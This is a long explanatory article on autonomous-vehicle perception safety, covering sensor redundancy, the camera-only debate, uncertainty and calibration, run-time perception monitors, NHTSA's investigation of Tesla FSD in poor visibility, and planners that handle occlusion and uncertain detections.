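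These are public detectors, scored frame by frame under a strict test. A reported box had to overlap the real one substantially, so a box around a pedestrian could fail if it was only about 40 centimetres off. Some of the shared errors also come from objects that are hard for any sensor to detect because they are small, far away or hidden behind something else. Missing a fully hidden object isn't a perception error, but several sensors can miss the same pedestrian because they are small, distant or partly hidden, and the independence argument leaves out such common causes.

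The table can't show how strongly rare failures coincide. Within 10 metres, joint misses could be at most about five times as frequent as if the sensors failed independently, because they can't outnumber the lidar's own misses. For channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, joint failures could be up to 100,000 times as frequent as if the channels failed independently. Cao and colleagues also did not separate their results by weather or lighting, which are among the most likely causes of joint failures.

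The importance of correlation depends on how safe the car has to be. From the figures in the table, the correlation between the two detectors' misses within 10 metres works out at about 0.16. If severe misses were correlated to the same degree, which nobody has shown, the formula ρp + p² gives the average time that each of two channels would need between its own severe misses:

| Target for severe misses by both channels | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.16 |
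|---|---|---|---|
| One in 26,000 hours (human level on German motorways) | 160 hours | 340 hours | 4,200 hours |
| One in 200,000 hours (MTBF of 10⁶ hours) | 450 hours | 2,100 hours | 32,000 hours |
| One in 10⁹ hours | 32,000 hours | 10 million hours | 160 million hours |

If the goal is a car as safe as a human driver, a second sensor channel helps a great deal, even if it shares many of the first one's failures. At a correlation of 0.16, each channel could have about six times as many severe misses as a channel working alone and the car would still meet the same target. If the goal is one error in a billion hours, two channels that fail independently must each average 32,000 hours between failures. If they share just 1 percent of their failures, that requirement rises to 10 million hours, too many to test directly. Extra sensors can therefore plausibly bring mediocre channels to human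 level, but multiplying the channels' failure rates is not enough to justify a claim of one error in a billion hours.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla rejects extra sensors and relies on cameras. *Tesla all in for computer vision* reports one argument for this choice: humans drive by sight, so cameras with good enough software should be able to do the same. Software also doesn't get distracted.

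Dolgov accepts part of this argument. Carscoops quotes him as calling cameras "a very reasonable way to go" for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he argues that a car with weak sensors stops improving too early to become much safer than a human. He thinks each further step, from 99 percent reliability to 99.9 percent and so on, takes about ten times as much work. As an example, he described a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar identified a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely see. One example doesn't establish where the limit for cameras lies, and both Waymo and Tesla have a commercial interest in the answer. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* adds that human drivers also move their heads, use memory and context, and can stop when they are unsure, so their record doesn't prove that a camera system is safe.

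Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argued in a 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025) that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", and asked which one wins if they disagree with the cameras. This is a real design problem, since a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for every sensor's false detections. But removing the lidar ends the disagreement without correcting the camera's errors, and leaves the car with one fewer way to detect them.

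Engineers have several answers to Musk's question, including the majority vote and SARFusion, a detector by Zhao, Zheng and Li. For each object, SARFusion chooses among a camera branch, a lidar branch and a fused branch. The researchers trained it to make this choice by degrading one sensor's data. It scored 72.5 percent mAP on the nuScenes test scenes. In simulated fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight, it outperformed the detectors they compared it with. However, the part that chooses can be wrong, and it judges the conditions from the same sensor data.

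Musk also claimed that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out at the time that Waymo was already testing cars on highways with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo's driverless service now includes a growing number of freeways.

Tesla said in 2022 that its Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active safety ratings without radar and had become better at automatic braking for pedestrians, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. This is some evidence that removing a sensor doesn't always make a car less safe. But the cars' software may have improved at the same time, and such ratings are based on a limited set of driver-assistance tests. It is also unclear whether removing radar contributed to Tesla's phantom braking.

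Cost is a stronger argument against extra sensors. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that a driverless taxi service for the whole United States would need millions of vehicles, and that cameras are cheaper than lidar. Cheaper cars could prevent more deaths in total than safer cars that few operators can afford, provided they replace human drivers sooner and are safer than those drivers. But the cost difference may be shrinking. According to Eastland (2026), in *特斯拉被困纯视觉* ("Tesla Trapped in Pure Vision"), Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, whereas the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars.

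Cameras also give Tesla video from millions of customers' cars, which it can use to train its software on rare situations. A company that uses several sensor types can do this too, at least for its cameras. Mobileye says it validates its camera software on data from billions of miles driven by customers with driver assistance. More training data doesn't help if darkness or glare has removed the object from the image.

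A camera-only car has some redundancy, because its cameras' views overlap. Tesla said in *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* that its cars could change lanes safely even without the camera in one of the door pillars. Overlap protects against a single blocked or broken camera, but much less against darkness, fog or low sun, which can affect several cameras at once. These conditions feature in NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving.

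In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Musk wrote that the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, replies that lidar supplies its own light and works the same at midnight as at noon.

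Lidar might still miss a kitten, because small objects return few laser points. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector found 47 percent of traffic cones and the lidar detector found about 45 percent. Cones were the only one of the five listed classes that the camera detector found more often. The study's lidar recordings came from a sensor with only 32 beams, and a denser one would return more points from a small animal.

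## Can a car tell when its own perception is failing?

Even a car with several kinds of sensor will sometimes perceive its surroundings poorly. It can still drive safely if its software detects the problem early enough to slow down, stop or hand over to a human. The warning can come from the detector's estimate of its own uncertainty, or from separate programs, called run-time monitors, that check perception while the car drives.

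### Noisy data and unfamiliar data

A detector can be uncertain because its data is too poor to identify an object. A distant pedestrian may cover only six pixels of a grainy night image, and more training can't recover the missing detail. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A detector can also be uncertain because an image is sharp but unlike anything in its training data, such as a picture of a person in a carnival costume. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training examples reduce it.

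To estimate the noise, engineers have the network output a variance along with each measurement. For a pedestrian's distance, it gives a best estimate μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

L = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

where y is the true distance. Suppose the estimate is off by two metres. If the network gave a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres, the loss L is 7.3. If it gave 2 metres, the loss is 1.2, and if it gave 10 metres, the loss is 2.3. Overstating the uncertainty therefore costs something too, and the loss is lowest when σ matches the actual error. Over many examples, the network learns to give large variances to the kinds of image on which it tends to be wrong. But the variance is itself an output of the network, so on unfamiliar images it can be as wrong as the distance.

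An ensemble is a better test for unfamiliar data. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Suppose five networks place an ordinary pedestrian at 19.8, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 metres, and the person in costume at 18, 19, 20, 23 and 25 metres. If each network gives a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in both cases, no single network signals a problem. The ensemble's total variance adds the variance between the networks to the average variance they report:

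σ²(total) = mean of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

where m runs over the networks. The total standard deviation is 0.33 metres for the ordinary pedestrian and 2.6 metres for the one in costume.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computing power of one. Dropout sampling requires training and storing only one network. It runs that network on the same image several times, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time. The spread of the answers serves as a measure of uncertainty, like the disagreement in an ensemble. But the car still has to run the network many times per frame, and 20 runs per frame at ten frames a second means 200 runs a second.

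Both methods fail when all the answers are wrong in the same way. In the handwriting experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, nearly half of each network's errors were on letters that all five networks misread. Wherever the five also gave the same wrong letter, an ensemble of them would have shown low uncertainty.

### Is 90 percent confidence right 90 percent of the time?

Calibration is the match between a detector's confidence scores and how often it is right. Engineers measure it by grouping detections with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct. This invented example covers 1,000 detections:

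| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 352 | 88% |
| 85% | 200 | 152 | 76% |
| 65% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 45% | 200 | 94 | 47% |

The detector is overconfident at its highest confidence scores, where overconfidence matters most. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of detections at each confidence level, is six percentage points.

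A simple correction often removes most of this error. The network computes a raw score z for each object and converts it into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Dividing every raw score by a constant greater than 1, called the temperature, pulls the confidences towards 50 percent. In the example, a temperature of 1.5 turns 95 percent into 88, 85 into 76, 65 into 60 and 45 into 47, which matches the last column. The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it doesn't make the detector better at telling real objects from phantoms.

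Calibration also holds only for conditions like those in which engineers measured it. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 objects a confidence of 90 percent, and 2 percent of them are in fog. If it is right about 90.8 percent of the time in clear weather and 50 percent of the time in fog, it is right about 90 percent of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though it is badly overconfident in fog.

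### Missed objects have no score

A detector gives the planner confidence scores only for the objects it reports, so a missed pedestrian comes with no score. The detector may have given her a low score internally and discarded her, like the bus that REG detected but did not report in Ceccarelli and Montecchi's test, or it may never have proposed a box where she stands. In both cases, the road there appears empty to the planner, which has no measure of how likely that is to be wrong.

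Calibration covers only the objects a detector reports, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still be dangerous. If it reports ten pedestrians at 90 percent confidence and nine are real, its calibration is exact. Its calibration would still be exact if it had missed nine other pedestrians, although its recall would be only 50 percent. Ensembles and dropout sampling also fail to flag an object that every run misses.

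Engineers can partly close this gap by having perception describe space as well as objects. An occupancy grid divides the area around the car into small squares and gives each a probability of being occupied. Even space that appears empty then has a probability, which engineers can check against recordings. The network can still give an occupied square a very low probability, so the car needs other evidence that perception is working.

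### Monitors that check perception on the road

One kind of monitor measures how unusual the input is. For each frame, the network produces a list of internal numbers, f, that summarises the image. Engineers record these numbers over many hours of normal driving and work out their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. On the road, the monitor calculates

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

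and raises an alarm when the distance D exceeds a limit. Simpler versions check the image directly for low contrast, blur or large areas of pure white. An unusual image may be harmless, however, such as a street covered in confetti. A familiar-looking one may contain a pedestrian whom the detector misses.

A monitor can also compare sensors with each other. If the lidar returns a cluster of points where the camera detector finds an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor can check the camera against a stored map in a similar way. If the map shows a large road sign 80 metres ahead and the camera detects it only at 40 metres, fog or dirt has probably cut the camera's range, although a tree may have grown in front of the sign. The map can't reveal that the camera has missed a car that stopped there a minute ago, because the car isn't on the map.

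Checks over time rely on objects moving continuously. A van in plain view cannot vanish within a tenth of a second, and a pedestrian cannot jump three metres sideways. The monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* combines such checks on an object's motion history with checks against lidar data to detect errors in distance and speed that are large enough to matter. History checks can catch an object that drops off the list, but not one that perception never detected, because that object has no history to check.

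The last step is to check whether the fault affects what the car is about to do. The monitor builds an alternative version of the scene in which the suspected error is real. If a van has vanished from the list, for example, the monitor puts the van back, moving at its last known speed. It then tests the planned path in both versions. The car can carry on if the path is safe in both, but the monitor triggers a fallback if the path leads to a collision in the alternative version.

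### How many errors can a check catch?

The miss rates that Cao and colleagues measured for a camera detector and a lidar detector set a limit on what a comparison between sensors can achieve. A monitor can detect one sensor's miss only if the other sensor found the object. Their figures give the following shares:

| Distance | Lidar misses that the camera found | Camera misses that the lidar found |
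|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 67% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 36% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 18% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 6% | 24% |
| All objects | 22% | 42% |

The lidar check works best at close range, where the car has the least time to react. At 25 mph a car needs about 13 metres to stop, so a check that catches about half of the camera's misses between 10 and 30 metres is useful. At 70 mph the car needs about 77 metres, and at that range the lidar found only a quarter of the objects that the camera missed. Better detectors would probably change these figures.

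False alarms also limit the check, because an object that only one sensor reports may be a phantom. The two lidar detectors that Kaul and colleagues tested each reported at least six phantom cars per frame on average. A monitor that treated each phantom as a possible camera miss would raise an alarm almost constantly. A higher confidence threshold for the lidar detectors would remove most of the phantoms, but also some of the real objects the check is meant to find.

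Checks that compare successive frames can detect a failure quickly. In the simulated highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, the vehicle ahead vanished from the list of detected objects. A monitor that runs ten times a second and raises an alarm after two frames without the vehicle would detect this in 0.2 seconds. That is soon enough for the software to keep the missing vehicle on its list and continue braking for it, but far too late for a human to help.

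A human driver needs several seconds' warning to stop for an obstacle at 70 mph. If an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car travels about 108 metres before it stops. The alert must therefore come about 3.5 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. A driver who is looking elsewhere and takes four seconds to respond needs about six seconds' warning. In fog that limits the view to 50 metres, a car at 70 mph would reach a stopped vehicle at most 1.6 seconds after it came into view. An alert triggered by the obstacle would come too late, so the system that monitors the car's perception has to respond to the fog.

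### The cost of false alarms

Dangerous impairments of perception are rare, so even a good monitor will raise mostly false alarms. If one impairment occurs every 1,000 hours, a monitor that catches 95 percent of them but also raises a false alarm every ten hours will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. A supervising driver who has learned that about 99 in 100 alerts are false may well ignore the real one. If the car has no driver, each false alarm may mean a needless stop, and a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, could make 1,000 such stops daily.

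A monitor can be far more usable if it raises an alarm only when a suspected fault could affect the car's planned path. If nine out of ten false alarms concern objects that could not affect that path, and the test keeps every real alarm, the share of alarms that are real rises from about one in 100 to about one in 12.

Drivers readily complain about cars that slow down for no reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency's closing report on phantom braking in Teslas, records that complaints to the agency rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. A company under such pressure can make its software less likely to brake or warn, but the software may then miss more real hazards. The same trade-off comes up in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's monitoring software, described below.

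### What a car can do after an alarm

In driver assistance, the human driver is the fallback. The system displays a message or sounds a chime, and may slow the car before switching off. This costs the manufacturer little, but it depends on the driver paying attention at that moment. Systems that let the driver look away from the road until the car asks for help must allow more time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after its request before it begins to stop on its own, except in emergencies.

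A driverless car has to reach a safe state on its own. The mildest response is to slow down. If the car can perceive only 50 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 55 mph. On a wet road with half the grip, it can do so from about 40 mph. The car can also avoid lane changes, leave the motorway, pull over, or stop in its lane and contact remote staff.

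None of these fallbacks is safe everywhere. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, and a car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it isn't publicly known whether either car had stopped as a fallback.

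### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised driver-assistance system, is the best-documented case of a perception monitor that may have failed on public roads. NHTSA is still investigating and has not found a defect.

When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is supposed to detect when something has impaired the cameras' view and warn the driver. A camera-only car can't check its cameras against radar or lidar, so the software has to rely mostly on the images themselves to detect a problem.

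On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, though NHTSA does not say that one led to the other. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million cars, based on four reported crashes.

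By March 18, 2026, the count had reached nine crashes, including the fatal one and another with an injury. The agency was concerned that alerts had come just before impact or not at all. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check over time might catch a vehicle that FSD had lost, but if FSD never detected the vehicle, only a warning about visibility could have helped.

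Even by Tesla's account, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. It also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes during part of the period, because limits in data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

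On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA also said it would examine six more recent incidents that may be related. The nine crashes do not give a crash rate, because the agency has not published how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. It has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

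NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, contains 24 requests. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. Together, these intervals determine whether a warning is of any use. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

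NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. It requests counts of correct and false alarms, and of correct and missed detections, for two versions of the monitoring software. These figures could show whether Tesla's monitor is insensitive by design or can't recognise glare and dust.

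The request that attracted the most attention was for the test records and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla's own analysis shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title is weak evidence of what the document found.

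Tesla says its cameras can cope with these conditions. On an earnings call in April 2025, an analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust. According to Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, chief executive Elon Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" because Tesla uses "direct photon count". Normally, a processor turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture fit for human eyes, which Musk said washes out the image and adds noise. Tesla's software skips this step and works from the raw readings. Musk said the car can therefore drive almost straight at the sun, and that in fog it probably sees slightly better than the average person. He had also told Electrek that ordinary radar made perception worse by adding noise.

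Skipping the processing could well help with glare, because raw readings preserve brightness differences that a processed picture loses. But it can't recover detail where the sun has driven part of the sensor to its maximum reading, or where fog has scattered the light before it reaches the lens. Even a car that sees through fog as well as a person does has to recognise how little it can see, and slow down. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars and software versions have photon counting, whether the cars that crashed had it, and whether it would have helped.

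The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla's X account said that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. However, a footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision. These claims about what FSD can do matter for safety because the driver has to take over when the system fails, and a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road closely in fog.

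Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. On August 6, NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension, giving Tesla until September 23 to answer the request about reducing false detections. As of December 5, 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

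## How can a planner drive safely on uncertain perception?

A fallback is for the rare moments when perception is too poor to drive on. Much more often, only some of what the car perceives is uncertain, and it has to keep driving. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposed that every stage of the driving software pass on its uncertainty along with its best estimate, and that the next stage use both.

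In one hypothetical example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. Perception detects the car but puts it in the wrong lane and misses its flashing indicator. If perception passes on only that best guess, the prediction stage will forecast that the car will go straight on. If it also passes on the chance that the car is in the turning lane, the prediction stage can calculate the chance of a turn, and the planner can slow the self-driving car in time. Several groups have since built and tested planners of this kind.

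### What a yes or no throws away

Suppose a detector gives a shape at the kerb a 70 percent chance of being a pedestrian. A planner that accepts only a list of definite objects needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the shape goes on the list as a pedestrian, just like one the detector is 99 percent sure of. With a cut-off of 80 percent, the shape is left off, and the planner proceeds as if nothing were there.

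A planner that receives the probability p that a detected pedestrian is real and in the way can compare the expected penalty of each action. This is the sum of the penalties for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose hitting the pedestrian has a penalty of 10,000. Braking hard avoids her but has a penalty of 10, because a vehicle behind might run into the car. Slowing gently has a penalty of 1 and removes nine-tenths of the danger, because it gives the detector time to collect more data. The expected penalty is then 10,000p for carrying on, 1 + 1,000p for slowing gently, and 10 for braking hard.

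| Chance of a pedestrian | Carry on | Slow gently | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7,000 | 701 | 10 | Brake hard |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 10 | Slow gently |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.01 | 10 | Carry on |

With these invented costs, the car should brake hard when the probability is above 0.9 percent and slow gently when it is between about 0.01 and 0.9 percent. Both thresholds are far below the cut-offs in the example, so a yes-or-no list would omit most of the cases in which the car should act.

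The rule depends on very small probabilities being accurate, which is hard to check. Of 30,000 shapes that each have a 0.01 percent chance of being a pedestrian, only about three will be pedestrians, so checking the calibration of such scores takes an enormous number of examples. Like a perception monitor, the rule also produces many false alarms, since about 99 of every 100 shapes with a 1 percent chance are not pedestrians.

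### Margins for position errors

Engineers can limit the probability of a collision instead of assigning it a penalty. This limit is called a chance constraint. For example, the planner may consider only paths on which the probability of hitting a pedestrian is at most 1 percent.

If the errors in her measured position follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the limit translates directly into a distance. The car must pass her with an extra margin of

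margin = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error, ε is the accepted risk, and Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations that an error exceeds with probability ε. Suppose her sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A 1 percent risk corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, or a margin of 0.7 metres. A one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 4.75, or 1.4 metres.

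Doubling the margin makes the car 10,000 times safer only if large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies. Real errors have several causes. In most frames, the error may be ordinary noise, but in a few, a van hides half of the pedestrian or the detector merges her with a parked bicycle, and the error is much larger. Suppose that in 1 percent of frames the standard deviation is 1.5 metres instead of 0.3. The overall standard deviation barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.33 metres, and the risk with the 0.7-metre margin rises only from 1 to 1.3 percent. But the risk with the 1.4-metre margin rises from one in a million to about one in 600. A margin that engineers calculate from typical errors can therefore be about right for a moderate target risk but far too small for a tiny one.

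Chance constraints can also leave the planner with no acceptable path, because predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian's predicted position grows to one metre after three seconds, the 1 percent margin grows to 2.3 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 1.6 metres to spare.

And a margin does nothing about a miss, because the planner can add it only around a reported position.

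### Planning with a belief

A planner can allow for people it has not detected by keeping a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the road, including the parts the car can't see. The mathematical framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each action changes both the situation and what the car will observe next. The planner looks for the course of action with the highest expected reward, taking into account the information it will gain later.

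Take a bus parked beside a crossing, with a 20 percent chance that a pedestrian is standing behind it. The car moves forward until it can see half of the hidden area, and nobody is there. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is in the other half is now

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 percent

If the car's view has not changed, however, seeing nobody is no evidence, and the chance should stay at 20 percent.

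Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, built a planner for this kind of crossing and found that the last point is easy to get wrong. Their software represents the belief as a set of imagined pedestrians, each with a position and speed, plus some samples with no pedestrian. The imagined pedestrians walk out from behind the obstacle, and when the car doesn't detect them, the software rules them out. In one simulated run, the belief that a pedestrian was there fell to zero while the obstacle still blocked the view, and the car accelerated and hit the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues fixed this by moving each imagined pedestrian back to its starting point for as long as that spot is hidden from the car.

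The planner also scores actions higher if they reveal more of the scene. It can slow down, which leaves more time to look, or move sideways. If the camera passes three metres from the side of a parked bus instead of 1.5 metres, it can see a person just beyond the bus's front corner from twice as far away.

In 600 simulated runs with pedestrians who hesitated, turned back, stopped or rushed out, the planner had a collision in 5.3 percent. A planner that reacted only to visible people had one in 82.2 percent, one that always slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle in 41.3 percent, and one trained by trial and error in 27.5 percent. Much of the planner's success depended on how likely it assumed a hidden pedestrian to be:

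| Assumed chance of a hidden pedestrian | Runs with a collision | Average time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The main result uses the 80 percent assumption, which suits a test where all five types of run involve a pedestrian. On a real street, most parked buses hide nobody about to step out, and a car that always assumed 80 percent would lose about two seconds at each bus. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could set the percentage from the context, for instance a high one for a bus stopped at a crosswalk. They did not test this, and if the model misread the scene, that perception error would make the planner's starting assumption wrong.

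### The cost of computing beliefs

An exact search over beliefs quickly becomes impossible as the planner looks further ahead. With five actions and three observations possible at each step, looking ten steps ahead involves 15¹⁰ branches, or about 580 billion. Planners therefore consider fewer actions, look less far ahead or test only a sample of the branches. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes POMDP methods as intractable for large problems and instead proposes a planner that allows for imagined vehicles in the blind spots.

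Chen and colleagues' sampling-based planner took 18 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor with 100 imagined situations and 100 candidate plans. With 500 situations and 400 plans, it took 89 milliseconds, just within the 100 available to a planner that runs ten times a second. These times are for one obstacle and one possible pedestrian, but a city street has many of each.

Sampling also tends to leave out rare events. If a pedestrian has a one-in-1,000 chance of suddenly sprinting, 100 random samples will contain no sprint about nine times out of ten. Chen and colleagues therefore made some of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, freeze or turn back while the planner tested its options. Doing this to 30 percent of them cut the collision rate from 9.5 to 5.3 percent, and doing it to 80 percent cut it to 2.3 percent. The average time to pass rose from 8.0 to 9.1 seconds.

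### Road users the car cannot see

Another approach to blind spots uses no probabilities. The planner works out every position that a hidden road user could reach, given limits on speed and acceleration, and keeps the car able to stop before any of them. It can use earlier observations to narrow down these positions. Suppose a truck blocks the view of a side road whose nearest 40 metres were empty. One second later, a vehicle on that road limited to 20 metres per second can have come at most 20 metres closer, so it is still at least 20 metres away.

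Hidden vehicles have been involved in crashes of driverless cars. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three that Waymo reported in 2023 and 2024. In one, a city bus hid a car; in another, a delivery truck hid a cyclist; and in the third, an SUV hid a turning vehicle. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as the distance it could see fell from 50 metres to 15. In their model the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within 15 metres, it must slow to about 11 metres per second.

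They compared three planners. The first ignored the blind spot, kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary vehicle just over the crest. The second added a safety filter, a separate check that overrides the planner when a hidden vehicle could make the current path unsafe. The filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, the car sped up again until the filter next intervened. The third planner took the blind spot into account from the start. It considered only plans that would let the car stop if a vehicle was there, and chose the one that would be smoothest and fastest if the road was clear. As a result, the car slowed early and gently.

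The test covered one lane and one hill, and it assumed that perception detects everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues suggest relaxing that assumption by treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden too. That would help with distant objects that perception detects late, but not with a pedestrian it misses 20 metres away in plain view.

### A rule for following distance

The best-known set of explicit safety rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rule for following another vehicle assumes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as is reasonable. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The minimum safe distance is

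d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the vehicle ahead, ρ is the reaction time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b is the car's own braking, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead brakes at 8. The minimum safe gap is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres. When the gap shrinks below that, the car must brake.

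The formula gives the wrong safe distance if its inputs from perception are wrong. Suppose the vehicle ahead is moving at 25 metres per second, but perception reports 30. The formula then gives a safe distance of 39 metres instead of the correct 56. A car following at 39 metres is 17 metres too close, but the formula does not require it to brake.

A small error in position can matter just as much. The RSS paper describes a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 metres per second squared if the vehicle is in its lane, but does not need to brake hard if the vehicle is at the roadside. These two positions may be only five metres apart, which is about 3 percent of the distance to the vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position relative to the lanes rather than the car. They also expect ordinary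 measurement errors to do little harm, because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps much more than the minimum distance.

RSS requires a car to allow for a road user in any blind spot, but only one that behaves reasonably. Without that limit, a car could never join a main road beside a building, because the building might always hide a vehicle approaching at enormous speed. RSS also lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance, so that no stopped car is hidden just in front of it. That assumption is false in Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues' simulated test, in which a fast vehicle changes lanes and reveals a parked car. RSS accepts that a collision may be unavoidable in such a case.

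### Uncertainty-aware planners against ordinary ones

*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, October 2026) compared three planners in 100 simulated encounters at a junction without traffic lights. The car had to cross while another vehicle went straight on, turned left or turned right.

The ordinary planner, which expected the other vehicle to continue in a straight line, collided in 36 runs. A planner with a 1 percent chance constraint collided in 10 runs, and Xu and colleagues' planner had no collisions. Their planner estimates the probability of each manoeuvre the other vehicle might make and how uncertain the resulting path is, then calculates the risk of a collision before it plans. If the risk from the most likely manoeuvre is above 1 percent, it restricts the car to the part of the lane that the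 other vehicle won't cross. A path always exists within that area.

In 14.2 percent of the chance-constrained planner's planning cycles, no path met the limit, so the car repeated its last valid command. The car got across safely in only 58 of the planner's 100 runs, and in another 32 it neither crashed nor got across.

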